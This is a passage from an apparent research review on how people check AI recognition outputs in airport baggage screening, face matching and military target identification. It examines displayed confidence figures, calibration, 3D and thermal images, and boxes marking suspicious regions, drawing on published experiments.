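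The formula also helps explain the other results. In the London face experiment, the system was right on every borderline pair, so doubting it on those pairs could not have helped. In Ng's main experiment, the wrong labels were on the true pairs with the most extreme scores. In the experiment with percentages, the errors did cluster near the cut-off, but people may not have been able to judge those pairs any better than the network.

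That last problem is likely to be common. In Zhou's experiment, the images with doubtful messages were also harder for people to search. Mueller and colleagues, like Carragher and Hancock, found that true pairs with borderline scores tend to look doubtful to people too, and that the link is weaker for mismatches. A score may therefore lead reviewers to rely on their own judgment when it is least useful.

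When reviewers in these experiments were in doubt, they could do little except look at the same image again. By contrast, a checkpoint screener can open the bag, and a border officer can ask for another document. If searches never failed, opening 36 bags that Zhou's 80% system graded as doubtful would correct 13 errors, compared with about seven for 36 bags chosen at random. The grade is therefore useful for choosing which bags to open, even if it doesn't improve the screener's judgement of the image.

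Software could also use the grade to decide which images a person needs to check. Kokje and colleagues suggest passing on only the cases where the system has low confidence. Zhou's automated-decision format hid every image judged safe, regardless of confidence. With the 80% system, it hid 62 of every 100 images, and six of those contained a forbidden item. If it had hidden only the images that the graded alarm would have marked "Safe", it would have hidden 42, two of which contained a forbidden item. The student would then have checked the 20 "Possible safe" images as well, with a chance to find the four forbidden items among them. Zhou did not test this version.

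## When does a displayed probability or accuracy figure mislead?

A displayed number can mislead people because it is wrong, as when a system shows 80% but is right only 70% of the time. A correct number can also mislead them if they misunderstand what it measures. A reviewer deciding whether to act needs to know how likely this particular output is to be right, but most numbers an interface might show measure something else.

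### Four numbers that look alike

Suppose face recognition software reports that a traveller matches a passport photograph. The officer might see any of four numbers alongside that result.

| Number | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | How alike the two faces are, on the vendor's own scale | How often pairs with this score show the same person |
| Classifier's confidence | How strongly the network favours its label over the alternatives | Whether labels with this confidence are right that often |
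| Probability that this output is right | The share of outputs like this one that are right where the system is in use | Which of those outputs are the wrong ones |
| Average accuracy | The share of all cases that the system gets right | Whether this case is easy or hard, and whether matches are as reliable as mismatches |

The officer needs to know the probability that the system's answer is correct. Developers can estimate it from either the similarity score or the classifier's confidence by running the system on cases with known answers and counting how often it was right at each score. Without that step, a score can still show which cases are more doubtful than others, and the Londoners in the experiment by Mueller and colleagues used it that way. The classifier's confidence is easier to mistake for a probability than a similarity score is, because it usually appears as a percentage.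 Neural networks also often show more confidence than their accuracy justifies.

### What 90% means when threats are rare

Even a carefully calibrated probability can become wrong when the system moves to a place with a different prevalence. Suppose a developer calibrates a baggage system on test images, half of which contain a threat. Among the images that receive an output of "90%", nine contain a threat for every one that does not. Since the test set held equal numbers of both kinds, an image with a threat must be nine times as likely to produce this output as an image without one. This figure is the output's likelihood ratio. To find what the output means elsewhere, multiply the ratio by the odds of a threat before the system examined the image:

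odds after the output = likelihood ratio × odds before

At 10% prevalence, the odds before seeing the output are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 9 gives even odds, so the output that meant 90% in the test now means 50%. The table shows the same calculation for other prevalences and for an output of "99%", which has a likelihood ratio of 99.

| Share of images with a threat | "90%" now means | "99%" now means |
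|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 50% | 92% |
| 2% | 16% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% |

An alarm in the thousand-bag example also has a likelihood ratio of 9, which is why so few of the alarms were correct. The conversion assumes that threats and harmless bags at the checkpoint look like those in the test. If smugglers hide threats better than they were hidden in the developer's test images, the likelihood ratio falls too.

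A designer can make this correction before displaying the number, but reviewers may then be tempted to dismiss an alarm marked "16%", even when a miss would be bad enough to justify a search. They may also correct the number a second time. Someone who sees an already corrected 50%, and knows that only 10% of bags contain a threat, might discount it again to 10%. The display should therefore make clear that the figure already allows for how rare threats are.

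### Telling people the average accuracy

Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, tested the effect of telling people how often an aid finds its target, the fourth number in the first table. They recruited 645 people without medical training to look for cancers in breast X-rays. Each person searched 200 images, 12 of which contained a cancer. All but one group had a simulated aid, which put a red box around the cancer in 4, 8 or 10 of those 12 images, depending on the group. The researchers told half of the groups with an aid beforehand that the box would highlight the cancer 33%, 67% or 83% of the time.

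People who were told the aid's accuracy missed as many cancers as those who were not, but they raised more false alarms. Their average sensitivity (d′) was lower, and they reported cancer more readily. These effects were small, and the rise in false alarms was detectable only with the two weaker aids, not with the 83% aid.

The disclosed percentage was a hit rate, meaning the share of cancers that the aid marked, but it is easy to misread as the chance that a box marks a cancer. All three aids also drew boxes on 47 of the 188 healthy images, and this was not included in the sentence that gave the percentage.

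| Disclosed accuracy | Boxes that marked the cancer | All boxes | Share of boxes that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 4 | 55 | 7% |
| 67% | 8 | 57 | 14% |
| 83% | 10 | 58 | 17% |

Someone who took "83%" as the reliability of a box would have overestimated it about fivefold. This could explain the extra false alarms, and Kunar and colleagues also suggest that disclosure made people trust the aid too much. But misplaced trust should have done the most harm where the stated figure was highest, and no harm was found there.

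They also suggest that people who heard about a poor aid may have stopped using it. In support of this, none of the three informed groups differed reliably from the unaided group in false alarms, while the uninformed group with the 33% aid raised fewer. Disclosure may therefore have removed a benefit of the aid rather than made people worse than they would have been alone. People who learned that the aid missed most cancers may also have searched the unmarked images more suspiciously. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know whether the extra false alarms occurred on images with or without a box.

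This experiment tested the effect of showing untrained people a system's average accuracy in a medical task. It is a good reason to be careful about which average an interface shows, but it is not evidence against showing a probability for each case, which it did not test. It also did not involve security decisions. Information about a system's errors does not always do harm. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, describe earlier work in which people searched more thoroughly and relied less on a cancer-detection aid after learning that it was more fallible.

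### Overconfident and underconfident systems

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how people use an AI whose displayed confidence is too high or too low. Participants judged whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 70% of the photographs for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Each person practised on 10 photographs and then judged another 30.

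In the first experiment, 126 people received no information about whether the AI's confidence was justified. After practice, they were asked whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one answered correctly, which is worse than random guessing. Most thought the confidence was about right.

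In the second experiment, another 126 people read a statement saying whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. After each practice photograph they learned whether they had been right, and at the end they saw the AI's overall accuracy in the practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now identified the problem. The table shows how often people adopted the AI's advice and how much their accuracy rose between their first and final answers.

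| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, not informed | Advice adopted, informed | Accuracy gain, not informed | Accuracy gain, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

A miscalibration of only 10 points removed about 40% of the benefit of the advice. Uninformed people followed more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more right advice from the underconfident one. People on average identified 65% of these photographs correctly without help, so those with the calibrated AI probably got about 77% right, compared with 70% for the AI alone. With either miscalibrated AI, most of that advantage over the AI alone disappeared.

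Telling people that their AI was overconfident did little to improve their decisions overall. They followed less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. They adopted the AI's advice less often than people using an equally accurate but calibrated AI did. Their ratings suggest that this was because they had come to trust the AI's answers less, as well as its percentages.

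People could hardly have noticed the problem from the practice alone. Even a system that was 80% accurate would get seven or fewer of ten photographs right about a third of the time, so seven correct answers are weak evidence of overconfidence. The explicit statement probably made the difference. It told people the direction of the error but not its size, and the example for the overconfident AI described a gap of 20 points, twice the real one. A designer who knows the size of the error can correct the percentage before anyone sees it, so people don't have to adjust it themselves and no longer have that reason for distrust.

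### Learning what the number means

People can correct for misleading confidence figures themselves if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched moving dots for a second, read an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots, and said whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so only the AI's stated confidence could help. Participants saw the correct answer after each of the 50 trials.

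| AI's confidence | Correct, first 10 trials | Correct, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

In the reversed version, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. In the last 20 trials, 44% of people in this group were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. According to Li and Steyvers' model of the learning process, people started out believing that more confidence means more accuracy. Those who failed to learn the reversed version ended up largely ignoring the number instead of treating high confidence as a sign of error.

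The task was easier than calibration usually is, because the AI's confidence separated its right and wrong answers almost perfectly. Based on the published distributions, the overconfident AI was correct about 26% of the time when it displayed "70%" and about 95% of the time when it displayed "80%". People therefore only had to learn the confidence level above which to trust it. With a real system, the confidence scores of right and wrong answers overlap much more, and people would learn much less from 50 trials.

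Security reviewers also rarely get such feedback. A screener who opens a bag learns whether the alarm was right, but usually can't tell after clearing a bag without opening it. Simulated threats could provide some of this feedback, but only if the system's confidence about them resembles its confidence about real ones.

### When both judges see the same misleading evidence

A perfectly calibrated probability can still help people little if it fits badly with what they already know. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested this with a card game and 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, people saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the whole pile would be red or black. They then saw an AI's probability of red and could revise their guess.

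The AI's probabilities were correct on average in every version of the game, but the researchers varied how the 21 visible cards related to those probabilities. Suppose the AI gives 60% for two piles, one with 75% red cards and one with 45%. It is calibrated because the average is 60%. In the least aligned version, the game favoured black cards when drawing a sample from the redder pile and red cards when drawing from the other. With the game's weights, people would see about 50% red cards from the first pile and about 70% from the second. They would then feel surer of red for the second pile, where it was less likely, and the AI's 60% for both piles would not help them detect the error.

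Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the AI aligned with a person when red never becomes less likely as both the AI and the person grow more confident in red. They counted the more common colour in the pile as the right one. Among people whose first guess was wrong, the share who finished with the right colour was at least 15 percentage points higher in the two better-aligned versions than in the least aligned one.

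That comparison overstates how much a better number could help, because the groups also saw different samples of cards. In the least aligned version, the cards pulled people towards the AI's view, so the AI disagreed with them less often when they were wrong. In a fairer test, the researchers kept the misleading cards and changed only the AI's numbers. They used data from 302 other players to recalibrate the AI separately for people with different levels of confidence in their own first guess. This raised the share of correct final guesses by about two percentage points, both for people whose first guess was right and for those whose first guess was wrong, though the evidence was weak for those who were wrong at first.

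A security system could use the same method only if reviewers first gave their own judgement and confidence, and if the developer had many cases with known answers. That is a lot of extra work at a busy checkpoint for a gain of two points.

### A threat estimate for distant soldiers

The US Army's Soldier Center tested a probability display in a simulated decision to shoot. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, had 36 soldiers wear virtual-reality headsets and analysed data from 29 of them. A figure in camouflage walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away. The soldier had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether the figure was a friend or an enemy, while watching nearby windows for a civilian.

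A box surrounded the figure in all three conditions. In two of them, a threat estimate from 0 ("100% friendly") to 100 ("100% enemy") also appeared above it, either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots. The display changed ten times a second, and the estimate became more accurate as the figure came closer.

Neither display noticeably changed the overall error rate, but the displays seemed to change which errors soldiers made about distant figures in the clearest camouflage. The table shows how often each answer was wrong for those figures.

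| Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box only | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 39% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 33% | 37% |

When soldiers saw only the box, they were cautious about calling a figure an enemy, and they were usually right when they did. Gardony and colleagues report that both displays removed this caution for distant figures, which they take as a sign that soldiers trusted the estimate more when they could see less. The published averages suggest that this shift was dangerous here, though a similar shift was sensible with masked faces. The share of "enemy" answers that were wrong roughly doubled, while "friendly" answers became no more reliable.

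The estimate was also least accurate when the figure was far away, which was when soldiers depended on it most. They answered after 3.3 seconds on average, so many may have answered before it improved. When an estimate changes ten times a second, users need to know how reliable it is at that moment, and a half-filled bar does not show this.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimates come from few soldiers and have wide margins of error. The 39% figure for wrong "enemy" answers with the bar also falls outside its published range, so at least one of those numbers must be a misprint.

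### Errors made with high confidence

A classifier usually calculates its confidence from the same image and learned patterns as its label. If a harmless object closely resembles a weapon in those patterns, the system will label it a weapon with high confidence, and the reviewer will see the same display as for a correct detection.

A well-calibrated probability can still fail to show which outputs are wrong. If a system is right on 95 of every 100 outputs marked "95%", the five wrong outputs carry the same number as the 95 right ones. *Unified Evaluation Of Neural Network Calibration & Refinement* separates calibration from refinement, which is how well a classifier's confidence distinguishes its right outputs from its wrong ones. A system that showed "70%" on every image and was right 70% of the time would be calibrated, but its number would not help anyone decide which outputs to reject.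 Even Zhou's most accurate simulated system, which made ten errors per 100 images, showed a confident "Danger" or "Safe" on four of them.

Some confident errors come from images unlike anything in the system's training. A conventional classifier has to choose among the categories it knows, so one trained only on cats and dogs may label a squirrel "cat" with high confidence. Newer classifiers can give such images low confidence instead. *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to these warnings. The 130 participants checked grids of 15 labelled animal pictures, with 18 seconds per grid. Five labels in each grid were wrong, and all five had a yellow border to show low confidence. One group saw errors on cats and dogs, which the system had supposedly learned to classify, while the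 other saw errors on small mammals outside its training.

On average, people corrected 4.6 of the five errors on familiar animals and 4.3 on unfamiliar ones, but they took about half a second longer per correction on the familiar ones. They also found it easier to understand how the system worked when it failed on unfamiliar animals. Harris and colleagues suggest that people became complacent when the errors were on unfamiliar animals, but caution that the difference in accuracy was small and could be due to chance.

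Every error in this experiment came with a warning, so the experiment shows how people handle flagged errors but not whether they notice errors the system makes with high confidence. Some participants also checked pictures that had no warning, and one complained that this defeated the purpose of the system. With a real system, such checking would be the only way to find an error made with high confidence.

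Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, included confident errors. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles and simulated advice that was right half the time, with a label of high, medium or low confidence. The published odds give the following rates:

- When people had first answered correctly and then saw wrong advice, 32% abandoned their answer if the advice had high confidence, and 12% did so if it had low confidence.
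- When people had first answered wrongly and then saw right advice, 35% still finished with a wrong answer if the advice had high confidence, and 86% did so if it had low confidence.

Accuracy rose by 20 points on puzzles where right advice came with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence, but by only 2 points where this was reversed. Fregosi and colleagues call the first kind of advice calibrated and the second miscalibrated, but calibration describes many outputs together, and a calibrated system will sometimes be wrong with high confidence. The two kinds of advice also came with different puzzles, so puzzle difficulty may explain part of the gap. Still, the experiment shows that the same label that leads people to accept good advice also leads some of them to give up a correct answer.

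A reviewer's own doubt might offer some protection, but the display can weaken that doubt. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. A reviewer who would have hesitated over a face or a bag may therefore hesitate less when the system displays high confidence.

To find confident errors, an organisation has to check some outputs that the system gives no reason to doubt. Random checks of the images that Zhou's 80% system would have marked "Safe" would have found one forbidden item for every 21 searches. Forbidden items are much rarer at a real checkpoint, so finding each one would take far more searches. The airport would also learn from those searches how often "Safe" is wrong, which it needs to know before it can display an accurate probability.

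## Does a second kind of image help people check the system?

A second image can sometimes reveal what the first one hides, which a confidence figure cannot do. Airport screeners find more bombs when they can rotate a 3D scan of a bag than when they see the same bag from two fixed angles, provided the pictures are equally sharp. It is much less clear that a second image helps people notice the recognition system's mistakes, because researchers did not design the imaging experiments to test this.

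### New evidence or a new rendering

Some second images, such as an X-ray from another angle or a thermal photograph, provide measurements that the first image lacks. Others are new renderings of data the machine already had, for instance in different colours, with more contrast or rotated to show another side.

According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, the colours in baggage X-rays are an artificial code for the density and rough type of each material. A region appears black if it is so dense that no X-rays pass through it. Changing the colours cannot show what lies behind a black region, because the scanner received no signal there. Taking an X-ray from the side or opening the bag may show it.

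A new rendering can still help people see something already in the data. Suppose a knife has a brightness of 102 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the clothes around it have a brightness of 100. Almost nobody would notice the knife. If software stretches the contrast so that 100 becomes 50 and 102 becomes 200, almost everybody would. But if the knife and the clothes both had a brightness of 100, they would look the same at any contrast. A rendering can bring a reviewer's sensitivity (d′) closer to the limit set by the data, while new evidence can raise that limit.

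The errors a reviewer could catch depend on whether the second image is a new rendering of the same data or adds new evidence. If the data showed the right answer and the software misread them, a clearer rendering may be enough. If a block of cheese and a block of explosive look alike in the data, a new rendering will probably mislead the reviewer too. New evidence can distinguish them, and it makes the reviewer's errors less correlated with the system's. The errors become more correlated again if the system has already analysed the second image.

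Computed tomography (CT) scanners X-ray the bag from many directions, so they collect evidence that a two-view machine lacks. They also let the screener rotate the scan or cut it into slices. This only displays data already collected, but it can reveal objects that were hidden in the views the screener saw first.

### Rotating the bag

The simplest extra evidence to give a baggage screener is a second X-ray angle. *Detecting Bombs in X-Ray Images of Hold Baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Mendes and Schwaninger, 2018) cites earlier experiments in which people detected more with two views than with one, but took longer.

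Their own experiment compared complete imaging systems. In hold baggage screening, an explosives detector examines checked bags first, and screeners see only those it flags. The researchers gave 84 professional screeners 256 flagged bags, half of which contained a bomb. Half of the screeners normally worked with 2D images and half with 3D. In the test, each screener viewed either 2D images from two angles or 3D images that they could rotate and slice.

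Average d′ was 1.97 with 3D images and 1.80 with 2D images, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .065). If participants had no bias toward either answer, this difference would raise accuracy from about 82% to 84%. The published test implies a 95% range from about zero to a gain of 0.35 in d′, so a useful benefit was still possible, although Hättenschwiler and colleagues describe performance as similar.

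Hättenschwiler, Merks and colleagues (2018), in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage*, also found no difference in d′ between 2D and 3D images. Screeners did better, however, when they used the 3D images with a set procedure for resolving alarms. Some of the benefit of a richer image may therefore depend on knowing how to use it. (A later review describes the addition as a box drawn around possible bombs, but it was a protocol for screeners to follow.)

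That review, in *Time on Task Effects during Interactive Visual Search* (Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues, 2024), also covers a 2022 online experiment by Parker and colleagues. The experiment gave 104 novices either two fixed views of a bag or a video of the bag rotating, which they could wind back and forth. At equal resolution, d′ was higher with the rotating bag. The researchers also taught some people to look for threats and others to identify and rule out safe items. This made no difference to d′, but those who looked for threats were more willing to reject a bag.

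Godwin and colleagues then ran two larger online experiments with several hundred members of the public. Software packed virtual bags with everyday objects and, in 20% of cases, a target such as a gun, knife or bomb. Some people saw each bag from above and from the side, while others could rotate it and zoom in. Those who could rotate the bags were more accurate but slower. As the session went on, people answered faster and became more likely to clear a bag. The researchers found no sign that these changes differed between the two displays.

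The best evidence from professionals comes from Latscha, Merks and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting bombs in hold baggage*. They randomly assigned 51 hold baggage screeners to see the same scans either from two fixed angles or as 3D images they could rotate and slice. Each screener judged 256 bags, half with a bomb. According to a July 2026 summary in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 35*, 3D images substantially improved detection, with more bombs found, a higher d′ and no significant change in the false alarm rate. CASRA says the gain was especially valuable for cluttered bags.

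CASRA also sells 3D training simulators, and the experiment used its training software. But the result agrees with the online experiments, and random assignment makes it more convincing than a comparison between airports.

| People | Images | Detection with 3D | Time with 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 screeners | Less sharp in 3D | d′ 1.97 against 1.80, not significant | 2 to 4 seconds longer |
| 104 novices | Equal resolution | Higher d′ | Not reported |
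| Several hundred online participants | Same virtual bags | More accurate | Longer |
| 51 screeners | Equal quality | More bombs found, higher d′ | Longer, mainly for cluttered harmless bags |

### Why the early comparison found so little

Image quality is the most likely reason. The 3D system in the experiment with 84 screeners failed two of six standard tests of image quality. For example, it could not show thin wires behind 7.9 mm of aluminium, and wires help screeners recognise a bomb. Being able to rotate the bag may have done little more than make up for this loss. When researchers kept quality equal, they found a clear benefit.

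This explanation still needs a direct test, because none of these experiments varied image quality and rotation separately. Comparisons at equal image quality show that rotating a scan helps, but not whether a particular 3D machine is better than a sharper 2D one, which is what an airport needs to know.

Lack of training does not explain the weaker result. Latscha and colleagues' screeners had long experience with 2D images and had never worked with 3D hold baggage systems, yet they did better with 3D after a short introduction. In the earlier experiment, screeners who were used to 2D images did about as well with 3D as with 2D.

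Experience with 3D systems may still improve detection. In that earlier experiment, screeners who worked with these systems had a higher d′ than the others with both kinds of image (2.05 against 1.72 on average). Hättenschwiler and colleagues suggest that 3D work gives people a richer memory of how objects look. *Experience with Searching in Displays containing Depth Improves Search Performance* offers another possible reason, that practice with depth teaches people to search more thoroughly. This would fit with 3D screeners spending 11 seconds on a harmless bag in 2D, while 2D screeners spent 8. But the researchers had not assigned people to these jobs at random, so the groups may have differed for other reasons.

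The type of task does not explain the mixed results either. 3D images helped both hold baggage screeners, who look only for bombs, and the online participants, who also looked for guns and knives.

The size of the target might matter more. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* describes an experiment in which people detected small calcium deposits more easily in a single 2D slice, but larger masses more easily in a stack of slices. People cannot look directly at every part of a stack, so they rely partly on peripheral vision, which is poor at fine detail. A thin wire in a 3D scan could be hard to see for the same reason, though the baggage experiments did not test this.

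Other tools try to reduce clutter instead of changing the viewpoint. *Image Enhancements in Three-dimensional Computed Tomography Baggage Screening* (Muhl-Richardson, Parker and Davis, 2024) describes two experiments with the same procedure, one on a 2D slice view and the other on "material stripping" in the 3D image. The published materials give the procedure but no results, so they do not show whether either tool helps. Both tools render existing scan data, so they could make an object easier to see but could not add measurements that the scan lacks. Material stripping could also hide an explosive by removing it along with food or clothing of a similar density.

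### What the extra seconds cost

In the experiment with 84 screeners, those accustomed to 2D images spent 8 seconds on a harmless bag in 2D and 12 seconds in 3D. Hättenschwiler and colleagues still expect 3D systems to save time, because their detectors raise fewer false alarms. They use 2015 estimates of false alarm rates of at least 35% for 2D systems and 15% for 3D systems, with each system processing 1,500 bags an hour.

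The next table repeats their calculation and adds a hypothetical third case, in which screeners see 2D pictures but the airport has the better detector. It assumes that all the bags are harmless.

| Detector and picture | Bags flagged per hour | Seconds per bag | Screening time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older detector, 2D picture | 525 | 8 | 70 minutes |
| Newer detector, 3D picture | 225 | 12 | 45 minutes |
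| Newer detector, 2D picture | 225 | 8 | 30 minutes |

All of the time saved comes from the detector. The 3D picture adds 15 minutes of work for every hour of baggage, which may be worthwhile if it helps screeners find more bombs. At these speeds, a 3D system saves screening time only if its false alarm rate is below about 23%, or two thirds of the old rate.

The balance is different for cabin baggage, where screeners look at every bag. Four extra seconds per bag would add 67 minutes over 1,000 bags. Opening the 3D view only for the 116 bags flagged in the thousand-bag example would add about 8 minutes, but screeners would not get a 3D view of the two threats the system missed.

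Latscha and colleagues' results suggest that the average delay may overstate the delay for easy bags. With 3D images, their screeners took only slightly longer to respond to bags with bombs, and the difference was not significant. The significant delay was for cluttered bags without bombs, where a longer search is most understandable.

### Heat and reflected light

An ordinary camera records reflected light, which shows colours, markings and surface detail. A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off, so it can show a warm person or engine in the dark. A thermal image would help someone see that a figure is there, but it might not show the camouflage pattern that distinguished friend from enemy in the US Army experiment.

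Faces also lose much of their detail in thermal images. *Universal computational thermal imaging overcoming the ghosting effect* (2026) describes TAG, a new imaging method that recovers texture missing from ordinary thermal images. Face-detection and emotion-recognition software worked on the TAG images but failed on the ordinary thermal ones. These software tests do not show how well people would recognise the faces.

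*Comparing Human Performance on Target Localization* (2024) tested eleven observers, who searched 150 images for towers among buildings and trees. Some images came from a thermal camera, and others from a near-infrared camera, which records reflected light just beyond the visible range. The researchers reduced the near-infrared images to the resolution of the thermal ones.

The researchers measured difficulty by how much detail the camera had to resolve across a tower before observers found it half the time. They counted detail in cycles, each made up of one light and one dark stripe. Observers needed 6.7 cycles in the thermal images and 5.5 in the near-infrared images, so the thermal images had to contain about 22% more detail. But thermal imaging was less affected by changes in conditions. For instance, clouds that cluttered the near-infrared images blended into the sky in the thermal ones.

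Each kind of image therefore has strengths that the other lacks, which is a good reason to combine them. But participants in this experiment did not see the two together, and the experiment did not measure false alarms, so we cannot determine from it how much a pair of images would improve sensitivity.

Muller (2006), in *Cognitively-Engineered Multisensor Data Fusion Systems for Military Applications*, tested software that merges visible and infrared images into one picture. To design it, she first asked people to think aloud while interpreting images from several sensors, under low and high stress. She then tested the software, which drew on their comments, with fighter pilots in simulated combat. She reports that the software showed promise for faster and more accurate target identification. The evidence is tentative, partly because she counted differences as significant at p < .10, a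 looser standard than the usual .05.

Fusion saves the reviewer from comparing two pictures under time pressure, but it can hide differences between the two sensors' images. When preparing one fused image, Muller removed vehicles that appeared in the infrared image but not in the visible one. That may have been sensible for her test pictures, but in a real display, a vehicle that only one sensor detects could be a hidden target or a sensor error, and the reviewer would need to know about it.

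Letting people switch between separate images preserves such disagreements, but they must remember one image while looking at the other. Muller's results do not show which arrangement is better for catching a system's errors. A reasonable compromise would be to show the fused image first and let reviewers open the originals when a case is doubtful, but someone would need to test whether busy reviewers do so.

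Turning a thermal image into something that resembles an ordinary photograph carries a similar risk. *Right Answer, Wrong Heat* (2026) tested 11 AI models that answer questions about infrared images. When the researchers replaced each infrared image with a version translated into visible-light style, accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.6% to 70.0%. But the average score for how well the explanations used thermal evidence fell from 1.44 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the models did not become noticeably less certain.

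The drop was largest for questions about counting and locating objects, which a model can often answer from the layout of the scene, and smallest for questions about heat. The test used models, and people might behave differently. Still, the result shows that a familiar-looking rendering can support the right answer while losing the evidence that made the thermal image useful. A reviewer who wants to check a claim about heat should see the original thermal image.

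### Do people correct more of the system's errors?

The hold baggage experiments come closest to answering this question, because screeners were checking bags that a detector had already flagged. In the experiment with 84 screeners, every harmless bag contained something that had triggered a false alarm, such as cheese or certain liquids. Rejecting a bag with a bomb therefore meant accepting a correct alarm, and clearing a harmless bag meant overruling a false one.

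If we interpret the bags in Latscha and colleagues' experiment the same way, 3D images reduced underreliance, since screeners accepted more of the correct alarms and so found more bombs, which is valuable for security. The 3D images did not measurably reduce overreliance, since screeners accepted about as many false alarms as with 2D images.

A better image can reduce false alarms in other tasks. *Mammography to tomosynthesis* reports 2018 experiments in which people searched for targets in either a flat display or one divided into layers, as in a newer type of breast scan. With the layered display, they found more targets and raised fewer false alarms, but took longer when there was no target. They had no AI output to correct, so this too is evidence about detection.

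The hold baggage experiments also included no bombs that the detector had missed. They had no group that judged the same bags without knowing that a detector had flagged them, so they cannot show how much the alarm itself influenced people.

These imaging studies show that people can detect more with a better image, but not that they become better at correcting a recognition system, because none of the studies tested each type of image with right, wrong and no output from the system.

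### How to separate better vision from better checking

An experiment could do this by extending Fysh and Bindemann's design from face pairs to bags. It would compare right, wrong and absent outputs, each with and without a second image. Every bag would appear in all six combinations, with a different group of reviewers seeing it in each one.

It would be misleading to judge the second image only by whether it helps more with wrong outputs than with no output. For example, suppose a second image raises a reviewer's d′ from 1.5 to 2.0, and the reviewer always gives the system's output the ideal weight. Half of the images contain a target, and the system is right on 80% of all images. The table shows the expected share of correct answers.

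| System's output | One image | Two images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 84% | 7 points |
| Right | 95% | 95% | Almost none |
| Wrong | 43% | 62% | 19 points |

The reviewer corrects far more errors with the second image without becoming more sceptical of the system. As with the unmasked faces, someone who sees more clearly needs the system's output less. If people behave this way, better detection should lead to better correction, but the experiments on trust and reliance give plenty of reason to check whether they do.

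Researchers can test whether a second image also changes how people treat the output by multiplying the gap between people's criteria by d′. Under the formula applied to the masked faces, this product measures how reliable people believe the output is. In the example, it is 2.77 with either one image or two. A lower product with two images would mean that people gave the output less weight.

The experiment should also include a third display that adds only a new rendering of the original data, shown for as long as the new evidence. If both additions help equally, the benefit probably comes from looking again or seeing the data more clearly. If only the new evidence helps with errors that were unavoidable using the original data alone, that would support paying for a second sensor.

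The wrong outputs should include both false alarms and missed targets, and some should be errors that a real system made. If the system is right 80% of the time, 20 wrong outputs require 80 right ones. Adding 50 images without an output gives 150 for each display, or 30 minutes of work at 12 seconds an image. Each reviewer would use only one display, so an airport could fit the test into a normal training session. Researchers should report separately how often reviewers accept correct alarms, clear false alarms and find targets the system missed, along with search time and workload.

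## Do marked regions and explanations help people see errors?

A box around a suspicious object helps a reviewer check that object quickly, but the reviewer can end up paying less attention to the rest of the image. Airport screeners missed more knives when an explosives detector sometimes marked something harmless elsewhere in the bag. Explanations of a system's output have sometimes increased people's trust in the system, but they have not clearly made decisions more accurate in recognition tasks. They worked better in a planning task, where people could check the system's reasons against facts on the screen.

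### How a box changes the search

A screener has to find a suspicious object before judging what it is. A correctly placed box saves time by showing where the object is, but a misplaced one slows the screener, who has to rule out the marked object and still search the rest of the bag. Eye-tracking research cited by Huegli and colleagues found that people look mainly at the marked areas.

Marking a harmless area can make a screener more likely to miss a knife elsewhere in the bag, because checking the marked area leaves less time for the others. Suppose a knife is equally likely to be in any of 12 areas, and a screener has time to check ten and recognises a knife whenever they look at it. They will find the knife 83% of the time. If the system puts a box around a harmless area that takes as long to rule out as three ordinary areas, the screener has time for only seven of the other 11, and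 the chance of finding the knife falls to 64%. It falls further if they stop searching once they have cleared the marked area.

### More missed knives

Huegli and colleagues tested how such miscues affected screeners who had to find 32 guns and 32 knives as well as bombs. The three groups differed only in where the explosives detector's 32 wrong alarms were.

| Group | Wrong alarms on harmless bags | On bags with a gun | On bags with a knife |
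|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The paper's abstract and methods section list 112 screeners, but its highlights list 115, a difference the paper doesn't explain. The researchers excluded seven screeners for unusually low detection rates and six for incomplete data, so the results come from 99 people.

Both groups with miscues found about 8 percentage points fewer of the knives than the group with only false alarms. Guns are larger and vary less in shape, and miscues affected their detection less. Only the group with both kinds of error found reliably fewer guns than the false-alarm group. Bomb detection was about the same in all three groups.

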